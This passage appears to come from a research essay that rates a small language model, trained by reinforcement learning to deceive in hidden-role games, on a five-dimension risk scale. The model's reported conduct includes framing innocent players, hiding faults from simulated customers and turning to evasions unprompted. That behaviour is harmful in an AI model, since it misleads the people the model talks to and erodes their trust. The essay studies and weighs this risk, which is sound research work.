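A project gets a score from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, and the highest score sets its level. Starace and colleagues assigned level 1 to a hidden-role agent that could only choose from fixed actions. They assigned level 2 to the LSPO Werewolf agent because it produces free text that could deceive people in an ordinary chat.

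They did not rate He and colleagues' Qwen3-4B. The scores below are my own, based on their descriptions of the dimensions.

| Dimension | My score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles at risk | 2 | It frames innocent players and withholds faults from simulated customers, which partly compromises autonomy and openness |
| Severity | 2 | Someone could use it to mislead buyers, mostly with moderate losses |
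| Reversibility | 2 | Victims could often recover money, but not private information they had revealed |
| Scale | 2 | A small model is cheap to run in many chats at once |
| Vulnerability of those affected | 2 | The training doesn't target vulnerable people, but nothing keeps the model away from them |

This puts the model at level 2, though it is a close call. One sign of level 3 is deception that may emerge unpredictably, and this model framed people and, outthe game, replaced lies with evasions without being told to do either. I chose level 2 because the share of assistant conversations in which it misled someone barely changed during reinforcement learning, and its hidden side did no better against an unfamiliar opponent. Evidence of a clear increase in either measure would move it to level 3.

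Another rater could reasonably disagree. The severity score is supposed to reflect the worst possible harm, however unlikely, and almost any fluent model could help a fraudster ruin somebody. Applied literally, that rule would put most language models at level 3 or above, including many that nobody trained to deceive.

The level 2 restriction on describing methods would also make papers vaguer, and so make disagreements like the one over outcome rewards harder to resolve. Since the basic training methods and many of the starting models are already public, leaving out details would probably slow other researchers more than it would protect anyone. I think a better compromise would be to share the trained parameters of models rewarded on the hidden side only with researchers who want to test probes or honesty training.
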